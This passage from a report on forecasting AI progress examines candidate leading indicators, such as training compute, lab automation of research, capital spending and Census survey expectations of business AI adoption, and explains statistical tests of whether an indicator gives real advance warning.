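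Researchers disagree on whether the metrics are leading indicators. Chan and colleagues describe the first metric as a leading indicator of AI's potential to do research, while Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call the metrics lagging proxies for automation. Toner and colleagues expect benchmarks to lead and data on companies' use of AI to trail. Whether a metric leads depends largely on what it is used to predict. The share of experiments that AI runs is a late measure of automation, but it is an early measure of capability if those experiments improve a model released six months later.

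How much they improve it depends on the work that AI can't speed up. The CSET workshop considered several possibilities. AI might automate more and more of the work, with each gain making the next one faster, or the gains might shrink and progress level off. People might also keep finding new tasks that only they can do. In another version, the parts that AI can't automate hold back everything else, which is **Amdahl's law**, a rule from computer engineering:

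overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 3.6 times as fast. If it does that 80% instantly, the whole job goes only five times as fast.

*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, June 2026) reported that Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, but that human review has become the bottleneck. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research.

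### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic has since published a broader measure, the share of its research and development work that Claude "leads". Bodkin and colleagues define Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude at least "collaborated", a lower level on the same scale, on more than 90% of the work.

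The share of work that Claude led grew more than 26-fold in six months, but Anthropic's progress sped up far less. Even the company's higher estimate, 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, does not establish a sustained doubling.

The two can be reconciled. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" when Claude's part in it crosses a threshold, so a modest improvement can move many tasks at once without saving much time on any of them. Amdahl's law also limits the overall speedup. If the 26% were a share of all working time and Claude did that work instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Some of the benefit may also appear only in models that Anthropic had not finished by August.

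A steep rise in this share won't necessarily bring an equally steep rise in capability. Two readings six months apart are too few to estimate a lead time. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a new model could change the ratings even if the work stayed the same.

OpenAI publishes different measures, including researchers' productivity, the speed of experiments, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of various lengths, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A fall in that share could mean that the agents need less help, or that people have stopped checking. The second is a real possibility, since Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying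 that he barely looks at raw code any more.

Because the two companies measure different things, their figures cannot be averaged into one series. Toner and colleagues judge that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to forecast how automated research will develop. Nearly all information from inside companies comes from voluntary, patchy releases. Companies have little reason to collect much of it, may want to keep it from competitors, and may choose what to publish with investors in mind. Recent transparency rules in the European Union and California do little to supply the missing information.

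Better data might not settle the argument about how fast AI will progress. When AI automates another task, people who expect fast progress see a step towards automating the rest, while those who expect slow progress reply that the easy tasks went first. Anyone building an index from such data should write down beforehand what reading would count against the index.

### Rating the candidates

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that forecasters often cite. They rate compute trends, capital investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as "high", continued scaling laws as "medium", and specific forecast dates and projections of economic impact as "low".

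These ratings describe robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each signal is. They do not measure predictive accuracy, according to a note that accompanies them. Training compute is rated highly partly because its record is long and consistent, but final-run compute probably fell between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 while capability rose. The ratings come from a review of existing work, not from a statistical test. Language models drafted most of the review's text under the direction of human researchers.

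The same report lists, but does not rate, five areas to monitor: novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in compute, and capabilities that matter for national security. Each relates to a question on which forecasters disagree. For example, evidence on whether very large training runs still bring the expected gains bears on how far current methods can go.

No one has measured average lead times for these candidate indicators the way Mitchell and Burns did for their series. The lead times below are inferred from how companies develop models and from the few cases above, so they are hypotheses to test.

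| Candidate | Why it may move first | Plausible lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-run training compute | Training comes before release | Several months if known at the start of the run, none if estimated after release | Better methods can raise capability while compute falls |
| Total research compute | Experiments come before the final run | Perhaps a year | Hard to tie to one model or date |
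| Algorithmic efficiency | Researchers find better methods in small experiments | Months inside a company, close to none from public models | Estimates vary widely and depend on the benchmark |
| Small-model extrapolation | Small models are ready before the large one | About six months to a year | Predicts loss better than task performance, and misses new methods |
| First successes on hard tests | Scores start to move before an ability is reliable | About a year in one recent case, probably shrinking | Lucky attempts, brute force and leaked questions |
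| Automation of AI research | Faster research should bring better models | Unknown | Few and incomparable figures, mostly from the companies themselves |

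## Indicators that may move before AI deployment

The deployment target above is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of US firms that report using AI, and a useful signal has to come 6 to 18 months earlier. Forecasters can measure something at nearly every step before a firm reports such use. Someone has to pay for a data centre, fill it with chips and connect it to the grid. The firm then has to find work that AI does cheaply enough, approve the purchase and train its staff.

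Capital spending, chips and power are indicators of **capacity**, meaning how much AI firms could use if they wanted to. Plans, hiring and subscriptions are indicators of **demand**, meaning how much they want to use and are ready for. Actual use can't exceed either one:

use ≤ min(capacity, demand)

So growth in capacity predicts growth in use only while capacity is the smaller of the two.

### Capital spending, chips and power

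Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 1.3% of American GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Epoch AI found in February 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. Sarma and colleagues treat such investment as a real signal because the investors are risking their own money.

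Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build, so the first payments for land and foundations may come up to two years before anyone uses the building. But servers make up about 60% of the total cost of owning such a centre, and the owner installs them late, so much of a year's capital spending probably goes on machines that will be running within months. Capital spending totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's delivery warehouses.

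Announcements come earlier than spending and are less reliable. Stargate, the data-centre project led by OpenAI, should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029 on current plans, but Epoch AI found only 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026. Counting the plan as operating capacity at that point would have overstated it by a factor of thirty. Requests for grid connections also come early, but many are speculative.

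Chip shipments are closer to deployment than some other early indicators, but a delivered chip still needs a building, cooling and power. Those may take a few months if the site is ready and much longer if it isn't. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. In 2025 the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Orders for memory and packaging could therefore give a slightly earlier signal than chip shipments.

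The power already supplied to a data centre shows how much computing it can run today, so it gives almost no advance notice of new capacity. Epoch AI looks further ahead by tracking large sites through satellite images and permits, much as economists track house building.

### When capacity limits use

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. During such a shortage, a new data centre can raise total use almost as soon as it opens, but in a glut much of its capacity would go unused. Rising prices and tighter usage limits suggest a shortage, while discounts and idle machines suggest a glut.

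However, the Census target counts firms, so a plumber who drafts one estimate with a chatbot in two weeks counts as much as a bank that runs thousands of AI agents. Because the plumber needs very little computing power, even a severe chip shortage might barely reduce the share of firms using AI. Capacity indicators are much better suited to targets such as total tokens or AI revenue.

### The price of a finished task

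A firm cares less about the price of a token than about the price of a piece of work it can use. If a person checks every attempt and the model tries again after each failure, the average cost is

cost per finished task = (a + c) / p

where a is the price of one attempt, c is the cost of checking it, and p is the chance that it succeeds. Suppose an attempt costs $0.50, checking costs $5, and half the attempts succeed. Each finished task then costs $11. If the model's price falls tenfold, the cost only drops to $10.10. If the price stays the same but the success rate rises to 90%, it drops to $6.11. A firm that can pay a person $8 for the same work would switch in the second case and not in the first.

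The tenfold yearly fall in running costs mentioned earlier is therefore a poor predictor of adoption where checking is the main expense. It is a better predictor for work that nobody checks closely, such as sorting millions of messages. List prices are public from the day they change, but success rates and checking costs differ between firms, and few firms publish them. Once using AI costs less than using a person, the firm still has to notice, run a trial and rearrange the work, and nobody has established how long that usually takes.

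### Hiring, subscriptions and revenue

AI companies hire salespeople before they make the sales. Epoch AI's March 2026 study of job postings at the leading developers found a fast increase in "go-to-market" roles, which cover selling a product and getting customers started with it. A new salesperson may need several months to find a customer and sign a contract, so the postings could lead adoption by three months to a year. The postings reflect the sales that developers expect, which may not happen.

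Job advertisements by firms that adopt AI are probably a weaker signal. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, found that firms adopting AI often trained their existing staff. A count of advertisements for AI skills would miss those firms.

Payments come later still. Ramp, a corporate card company, publishes an index of businesses' paid AI use. Firms usually subscribe to a product at about the time they start using it, so the index moves at roughly the same time as deployment. It misses firms that rely on free tools, and Ramp's customers may not be representative of American firms.

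Revenue can grow because a company gains customers or because existing customers spend more. When Epoch AI examined OpenAI's revenue in October 2025, it had tripled every year since 2024, a pace that would multiply it about sixfold in twenty months. Over a period of about that length, from the beginning of 2024 to September 2025, the share of American firms using AI in production rose from 4.6% to 10%, according to EIG, a Washington think tank. The rest of the growth must have come from consumers, customers abroad and firms that already used AI and bought more of it. Publicity can also increase usage. Claude's usage rose by over 40% in early 2026 while the product was getting unusual attention.

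### The Census Bureau's two questions

The best-documented indicator of demand comes from the same survey as the target, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Census Bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and contacts a different group every two weeks, reaching each business about every twelve weeks. Since September 2023 it has asked whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. They can answer yes, no or "do not know".

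The question on expected use can give at most six months' warning, and less when a firm plans to start sooner. Publication delays take up little of that time because the Bureau releases new figures every two weeks.

In February 2024, 6.6% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. Bonney and colleagues compared each firm's current and expected use over that winter and found that about half of the firms expecting to use AI already did. Only 2.8% of all firms were non-users who planned to start, and 0.7% were users who planned to stop. Another 14% did not use AI and did not know whether they would. If a fifth of these undecided firms had started, they would have equaled the number of non-users who planned to start.

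The Bureau includes firms that answered "do not know" when it calculates the shares. Excluding them raises current use in February 2024 from 5.4% to 6.0%, and expected use from 6.6% to 8.6%. The gap between expected and current use, which someone building an indicator might take as the signal, more than doubles. The response rate also fell, from about 16% of businesses in that first winter to around 10% two years later (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). If firms that use AI are more willing to answer questions about it, a falling response rate could change the measured shares even if actual use stayed the same.

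### How accurate the expectations were

For five dates, published figures cover both the AI use firms expected and the use they reported about six months later. The last column shows the error from assuming that use would stay the same.

| When firms answered | Expected use | Use about six months later | Error of expectation (points) | Error of "no change" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6.3% | 5.4% | +0.9 | −1.7 |
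| February 2024 | 6.6% | about 5.7% | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% | about 0 | about −2 |
| October–December 2025 | 20–21% | just over 21% | 0 to −1 | about −3 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 22% | 21.7% | +0.3 | about −4 |

The starting value of about 5.7% is inferred from the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, in which Allen (2026) reports that use rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. The outcome for early 2025 is also from Allen, who describes use at the end of June as in line with expectations.

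The two latest outcomes come from secondary sources. TechInformed took the second-quarter 2026 figure of just over 21% from a government working paper. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The AI Divide In Businesses* took the July figure from an analysis of Census data by WeWork, the office-rental company. The second-quarter figure looks a little high, since the Census Bureau's readings had not passed 20% by 3 May. The last two rows cover nearly the same months, so together they amount to little more than one test.

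Expectations beat the no-change forecast on four of the five dates, which is encouraging, but a trend line would have been harder to beat because the series keeps rising. Trend lines also fail when the pace changes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) extended the previous year's trend and projected that it would take another six years for 25% of firms with at least 250 employees to use AI. By spring 2026, 37% of firms that size reported using it. The survey question had become broader by then, but even half of that 37% would be well above the trend.

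*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, the working paper by Highfill and Samuels behind TechInformed's figure, covers the whole period from 2023 to 2026. It found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. The forecasts came within 2 points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. An error of 2 points matters here because use changed by only 0.3 to 4 points in six months on the dates in the table. Firms also underestimated adoption while it was growing unusually fast, which is when a forecaster most needs a warning.

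Large firms seem to have been the most optimistic at the start. In the winter of 2023–24, 11% of firms with at least 250 employees expected to use AI within six months, but the fitted trend in their AI use had reached 7.8% by August 2024. Among the smallest firms, 7.0% expected to use AI, and the fitted trend reached 5.8%.

In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 16% of businesses used AI and a further 5% planned to adopt it "in the future". That 5% is of little use for forecasting because the plans had no deadline, so nobody can ever score them as a false alarm.

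### The change of wording in November 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about their use of AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed this to "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI. The old wording was also unclear for some firms. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company doesn't make goods in the way a factory does.

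| | Last readings, old wording | Average of first four readings, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Current use | about 10% | about 18% |
| Expected use | about 14% | about 21% |

Some of the rise could be real growth. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits two connected lines to the old series and finds growth of 4.4 points a year in the later part. At that pace, use would have risen by about one point between early October and the end of December. The other seven points or so came from the new question. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) treats the change as a natural experiment and reaches the same conclusion. European data support this conclusion, because only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales.

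Allen found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so multiplying all the old figures by 1.8 wouldn't repair the series. Each industry would need its own factor. Expected use rose less than current use, which narrowed the gap between them from four points to three. Someone watching that gap might have concluded that firms were scaling back their plans.

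The change could also have triggered the deployment target by mistake. If a builder had started at 10% in September 2025 and joined the two series, the threshold would have been 20%, and the July 2026 figure of 21.7% would have exceeded it. The rule for a changed question requires starting again, at 18%, which puts the threshold at 28%, about 6 points above the July figure.

The new wording also prevented a good test of the old question. In the autumn of 2025, expected use was four points above current use, the widest gap on any of the dates here. The Bureau stopped asking the old question before the six months were over, so nobody can tell whether the gap correctly signaled faster adoption or was a false alarm.

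### Why better models need not bring more users

In July 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 21.7% of American firms reported using AI in any part of their business. In a separate household survey that Allen reviews, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, when the Census figure for firms was below 20%. The figures differ partly because most American firms are tiny, while most employees work for large ones, where use is more common. Some employees also use AI without their employer's knowledge. The delay between a model's release and its use at work therefore depends heavily on whether the target counts workers or firms.

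AI adoption followed capability only loosely from December 2025 to early May 2026. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index passed 155 in December and 160 in April. Over the same months, AI use rose among larger firms but did not change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In May it was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. All these firms could buy the new models as soon as they came out, so differences in what models can do don't explain the gaps.

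Differences between firms explain more about AI adoption than improvements in models do. The St. Louis Fed reports that American workers use AI more than European workers largely because of differences in the make-up of the workforce and how firms are managed. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with no plans to use AI most often said it did not apply to their business. A model's higher score on a mathematics test is unlikely to change that view at a roofing company, for example. Firms that did adopt AI often had to train people, design new routines and buy cloud services, and a new model does little to shorten that work.

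A firm that has started using AI may still use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of senior executives in four countries, found that 69% of businesses used AI. But in the American survey of executives that Allen describes, the most common answer about AI use was up to one hour a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms counted as users in the Census survey used AI in three or fewer business functions. The share of firms using AI can therefore rise for years before AI does much of their work, and can level off while the amount of work AI does keeps growing.

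The dates on which capability and adoption sped up are a poor guide to the delay between them. Poleg puts the acceleration in adoption at late August 2024, over four months after Epoch's best estimate for capability. But the capability date is very uncertain, and Poleg calls the adoption date exploratory. If capability really sped up with the first reasoning models that September, adoption sped up first.

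Epoch AI reviewed AI forecasts for 2025 and found that they were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on real-world effects.

### Comparing the candidates

The indicators with the longest leads are the least closely tied to the target. Capital spending may move a year or two ahead, but computing capacity hardly limits whether a small firm tries a chatbot. Firms' stated plans are directly about the target, but they reach only six months ahead, the shortest warning in the 6-to-18-month range. Someone building an indicator could shorten that range or choose a target that depends more on computing capacity, such as total tokens, as long as they choose before testing.

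As with the capability candidates, the lead times below are hypotheses, apart from the few checks on firms' plans.

| Candidate | Capacity or demand | What must still happen | Plausible lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Capacity | Building, installing chips, finding customers | Months for servers, up to about two years for new sites | Includes spending unrelated to AI, and customers may not come |
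| Chip shipments | Capacity | Installation, power, finding customers | A few months to a year | Chips may go to training or wait for a site |
| Data-centre power in operation | Capacity | Firms must want to use it | Close to none in a shortage, unknown otherwise | Barely limits the number of firms using AI |
| Price per finished task | Demand | Trial, approval, new routines | Unknown | Success rates and checking costs are mostly private |
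| Firms' stated plans | Demand | Firms must carry them out | Up to six months | Many undecided firms, and sensitive to wording |
| Hiring of sales staff by AI companies | Demand | Finding customers, signing contracts | Perhaps three months to a year | Reflects the sellers' hopes |
| Paid subscriptions | Demand | Little or nothing | Close to none | Misses free use, and customers of one payment company may be unusual |
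| AI companies' revenue | Demand | Nothing, since customers already use the product | None for first use | Mixes new customers with larger bills |
| Capability scores | Neither directly | The firm must have a use for the model, then train staff and change routines | Unknown, and years for many firms | Adoption differs widely among firms with access to the same models |

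## Testing whether an indicator gives advance warning

The lead times in the two tables of candidates still need testing. Counting months between turning points, as Mitchell and Burns did, doesn't show how often an unrelated series would have had similar lead times. *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators* notes that the economist Tjalling Koopmans criticised their work in 1947 for lacking a formal statistical framework. Economists have since developed one. A builder should follow its steps in order, because a mistake at an early step can let an unrelated series pass the later ones.

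### State the reason for the lead first

Before looking at the data, the builder should write down why the indicator should move before the target, in which direction, and roughly how many months ahead. Otherwise, a search across enough indicators and lags is likely to find a match by chance. Testing each of the fifteen candidates in the two tables at twelve monthly lags makes 180 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about nine would look significant even if none of the candidates were related to the target.

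If a builder writes down beforehand that training compute should lead capability by three to twelve months, and the strongest correlation appears at thirty months, the result counts against the builder's explanation. Without that written prediction, the builder could easily think of a reason for a thirty-month lead.

The reason also matters to whoever has to act on the warning. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) argue that policymakers are likely to ignore signals they cannot interpret intuitively. This is partly why the three economists keep their own indicators simple.

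### Remove the shared trend

Training compute, AI revenue, capability scores and the share of firms using AI have all risen for years. Any two rising series will correlate strongly, whether or not they are connected. The figures below are invented.

| Quarter | Indicator | Change | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 5 | – |
| 2 | 13 | +3 | 6 | +1 |
| 3 | 14 | +1 | 9 | +3 |
| 4 | 17 | +3 | 10 | +1 |
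| 5 | 18 | +1 | 13 | +3 |
| 6 | 21 | +3 | 14 | +1 |

The correlation between the levels of the indicator and the target is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, because both series start low and end high. The correlation between their changes is −1, because the target rose less whenever the indicator rose more.

A longer record makes this worse. Suppose the indicator is a + bt plus noise and the target is c + dt plus unrelated noise, where t is time and both slopes are positive. Then

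correlation ≈ bdV / √((b²V + σ₁²)(d²V + σ₂²))

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the noise, and V is the variance of t, about n²/12 for n periods. As n grows, V swamps the noise and the correlation approaches 1. So a builder with twenty years of data would get a more convincing false result than one with five.

The usual remedy is to compare changes, or percentage changes if the series grow exponentially. This also helps with series that wander without a steady trend, which often correlate by accident. Another option is to measure each series as a distance from its trend, but the trend must come from past data only, because a line fitted through the whole record reflects what happened later. Aldasoro and colleagues recalculate the trend at each date from the figures up to that date.

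### Compare the series at several lags

The builder next correlates the target's change in each period with the indicator's change k periods earlier, for every k in the range written down at the start. With monthly data, a correlation that peaks at k = 3 suggests a three-month lead. If the indicator's figures come out two months late, it gives only one month of usable warning.

In the invented table, the correlation of changes is −1 at a lag of zero and +1 at a lag of one quarter. Real results are much less clear. Correlations between unrelated series of n independent observations usually fall within about ±2/√n. This range is ±0.26 for 60 months of data and ±0.49 for the 17 record-setting models that Epoch AI used to look for a change in the pace of capability. With so few observations, only a strong relationship would stand out.

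The direction of the relationship can also depend on the lag. Cecchetti (1995), in *Inflation Indicators and Inflation Policy*, found that when American industry used more of its capacity, inflation was higher one to two years later but lower three to four years later. Someone who accepts any lag and either direction when testing an indicator can count almost any result as a success.

### Check what the target's own past can predict

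In the invented table, the target's changes alternate between 1 and 3, so a forecaster can predict the next change without the indicator. The perfect correlation at one quarter therefore doesn't improve the forecast.

Granger's test deals with this by comparing two models. In the formulas below, y is the change in the target, x is the change in the indicator, e is the error, and p is the number of past periods included:

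Own past only: yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

With the indicator: yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + … + cₚxₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

If every c is zero, the indicator adds nothing. But the longer model will nearly always fit a little better, because its extra terms can fit noise. The builder therefore calculates

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/p] / [S₁/(n − 2p − 1)]

where S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared errors without and with the indicator. Say there are 60 monthly observations and three past months in each model, and the indicator cuts the sum of squared errors from 100 to 85. Then F is (15/3)/(85/53), or about 3.1. Chance alone would give a value above about 2.8 only 5% of the time, so the indicator passes. (This simple version assumes that the errors are independent and equally variable. Economists normally use a version that relaxes the second assumption, and sometimes the first as well.)

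Passing Granger's test is weak evidence that an indicator will keep working. In Stock and Watson's study of seven countries, 44% of the relationships tested for predicting output passed over the full period. For forecasts two quarters ahead, only 12% of the predictors improved on a forecast from output's own past in both halves of the period. Predictors that passed Granger's test were no more likely to improve on that forecast in both halves than those that failed.

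### Forecast data that the model has not seen

A model fitted to the whole record has already used the outcomes it seems to predict. To avoid this, the builder goes back to an earlier date and forecasts from there. For the first quarter of 1990, that means fitting the model to data up to the end of 1989, recording the forecast, adding the new quarter, and repeating. Every choice, including the number of past periods, has to use only earlier data. The score is

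relative error = average squared error with the indicator / average squared error of the benchmark

A value below 1 means the indicator improved the forecast. Stock and Watson's benchmark was a forecast based on the target's own past values. For a series that rises steadily, as most AI measures do, the builder should also try a plain trend line as a benchmark.

An indicator can lose its predictive power simply because the target becomes easier to predict without it. Stock and Watson used the American interest rate spread to forecast output growth a year ahead. The mean squared error of these forecasts was 0.48 times the benchmark's in 1971–84 and 2.51 times the benchmark's in 1985–99. The benchmark's typical error fell from 3.2 percentage points to 1.3 between the two periods, which implies that the spread's barely changed, from about 2.2 points to 2.1.

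How well a model fits past data is a poor guide to how well it will forecast. Using data from 1967 to 1994, Cecchetti ranked models based on seventeen inflation indicators, first by how well they fitted the first ten years and then by how well they forecast later inflation. The correlation between the two rankings was between −0.13 and 0.15 at every forecast horizon he tried, so picking the best-fitting model was about as good as picking at random.

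A forecast can also beat its benchmark and still be of little use. Between 1982 and 1994, the commercial forecaster DRI predicted American inflation one quarter ahead with a typical error of 1.54 percentage points, compared with 1.88 for assuming no change. Cecchetti calculates that a 90% interval around DRI's forecast would have been more than five points wide.

### Use the figures available at the time

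Even a careful test of this kind can go wrong if it uses historical data that have since been revised. In 1991 Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested whether the American leading index improved forecasts of industrial production, using monthly figures from the 1970s and 1980s. The index improved the forecasts when they used the revised figures, but not when they used the figures available to forecasters at the time (real-time data), as McGuckin and Ozyildirim report in a paper for the Conference Board. Later studies with real-time data have reached different conclusions about how useful the index is.

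Like data revisions, changes to an index's components can introduce hindsight into a test. The people who maintain an index replace components that have stopped working, as the Conference Board did in 2012. Testing today's ten components on the 1980s therefore means testing a list chosen by people who knew how the 1980s turned out. A fair test requires the components, weights and figures that were in use at the time.

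This problem mostly doesn't affect share prices and interest rates, which are known at once and not revised. AI indicators are more vulnerable to it. Estimates of a model's training compute can change long after its release, and Epoch AI's recalculation of its capability index moved the date of one threshold crossing by more than three weeks. Saving a dated copy of every series each month makes a proper real-time test possible later, but only if the saving starts well before the test is due.

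### How rarely predictive power lasts

Stock and Watson based their conclusion that indicators often stop working on year-ahead forecasts. They tested 211 combinations of an asset price, a country and a measure of output, and did the same for inflation. The last column below shows how many combinations would have beaten the benchmark in both periods if success in one were independent of success in the other.

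| Target | Beat the benchmark, 1971–84 | Beat it, 1985–99 | Beat it in both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 31% | 26% | 10% | 8% |
| Inflation | 25% | 36% | 6% | 9% |

A good record in the first period was thus almost no help in picking indicators for the second. Success in one country also did little to predict success in others. In 1985–99 the interest rate spread forecast output growth better than the benchmark in Canada and Japan, but not in France, Germany, Italy, Britain or the United States.

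Chance might explain some of this. To find out how much, Stock and Watson simulated 5,000 pairs of series whose relationships never changed, and measured how far the relative error moved between the two periods. The middle half of the simulated changes covered a range of 0.12, compared with 0.34 in the real data, so many of the real relationships probably did change.

One indicator that notably failed was the gap between the interest rates on companies' short-term debt and on Treasury bills. In 1989, Stock and Watson picked it out as a strong predictor of output, using data from 1959 to 1988, but it did not rise sharply before the recession of 1990–91. In an earlier version of their review, they report one explanation, that the recession came largely from non-monetary events that could not have shown up in this gap. The market for companies' short-term debt had also changed for unrelated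 reasons.

### Scoring warnings of events

Many users don't need a growth forecast. They want to know whether to prepare for an event, and for that they need a yes-or-no signal. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, gave each of their indicators a threshold and treated a crossing as a warning that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. Every month then falls into one of four groups. Here is an invented record of 60 months:

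| | A shift follows within the stated period | No shift follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 8 correct signals | 6 false alarms |
| No signal | 4 missed months | 42 correct silences |

The indicator signalled in 8 of the 12 months when it should have, or 67%, and in 6 of the 48 months when it should not have, or 12.5%. The **noise-to-signal ratio** divides the second rate by the first:

(6/48) / (8/12) ≈ 0.19

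A random signal would score about 1, and lower is better. A shift followed 8 of the 14 signals, or 57%, but only 4 of the 46 months without a signal. A forecaster who knew only the base rate would have put the chance of a shift at 12 in 60, or 20%, so both a signal and its absence are informative.

It is easy to misread the ratio as a count of false alarms. Aldasoro and colleagues describe a ratio of roughly 20% as one false call for every five correct ones, but that holds only when the months before a shift are as common as the other months. In the invented record, nearly the same ratio comes with three false alarms for every four correct signals. The general rule is

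odds of a shift after a signal = odds before the signal / noise-to-signal ratio

With a starting chance of 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.33, which gives the 57% probability above. If only 5% of months came before a shift, the same ratio would give a probability of only 22%, so nearly four in five signals would be false alarms.

The share of all months that the indicator got right is even more misleading. Here it is 50 out of 60, or 83%, but someone who never gave a warning would have been right 80% of the time.

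A firm that prepared for a shift after each of the 14 signals would pay for preparation 14 times and benefit from it 8 times. Preparing is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit when a shift follows is more than 1.75 times the cost of preparing once.

Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* developed the method further and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* reports that in other tests the method did better than random guessing, but gave many false alarms and could not predict exactly when a crisis would come.

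### Choosing a threshold, and checking the timing

A lower threshold catches more shifts but also gives more false alarms. The middle row of the table below repeats the record above, and the other rows show how the same indicator might have performed at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct signals | False alarms | Share of warning months caught | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
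|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 of 12 | 1 of 48 | 33% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Middle | 8 of 12 | 6 of 48 | 67% | 12.5% | 0.19 |
| Low | 11 of 12 | 20 of 48 | 92% | 42% | 0.45 |

The high threshold has the best ratio but misses two thirds of the months it should catch. Kaminsky and colleagues set their thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises. Aldasoro and colleagues choose the threshold with the lowest ratio among those that catch at least two thirds of crises.

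A **ROC curve** (receiver operating characteristic) plots the share caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen month before a shift has a higher reading than a randomly chosen other month. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Joining the three points above to the corners of the graph gives an area of about 0.85. The area is helpful when nobody can say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, because it doesn't depend on one threshold.

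But it ignores when the signals came. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2014) therefore adds requirements for timing and stability. A warning has to come early enough to act on. Banks may get a year to meet a higher capital requirement, so a regulator can do little with three months' notice. But if a warning comes too early, people stop taking it seriously while the boom continues. Stability means the indicator should not become less reliable as the crisis approaches.

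Calculating the area separately for each quarter before a crisis shows whether an indicator meets these requirements. These are some of the results from Aldasoro and colleagues:

| Indicator | 12 quarters before | 8 quarters before | 1 quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit relative to GDP, compared with trend | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Debt payments relative to income | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Property prices, compared with trend | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

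Property prices give useful warning two years before a crisis, but they tend to fall back towards their trend in the final year. A regulator would then see the warning disappear and couldn't tell whether the risk had passed. The credit measure is steadier, but it often starts signalling five to seven years ahead, and the scoring counts signals that early as false alarms even when a crisis follows.

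### What AI forecasters have tested

AI forecasting has very little of this evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration (for example, whether events that forecasters give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time). The field also lacks independent checks of its most influential models.

Nobody can score the long-range forecasts yet, but they have been unstable. Between two surveys of AI researchers about a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task became 13 years earlier, and the median date for the full automation of labour became 48 years earlier, moving from 2164 to 2116. Different wordings of the same question can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The latest dates may still be right, but this instability makes them a poor standard for testing an indicator.

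Short-range forecasts have a better record, at least on the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025. This is encouraging, but a single year's forecasts are closer to one test than to many, because one unexpected model can make them all wrong in the same direction. It is also easier to forecast a benchmark score accurately than to forecast it more accurately than a trend line would.

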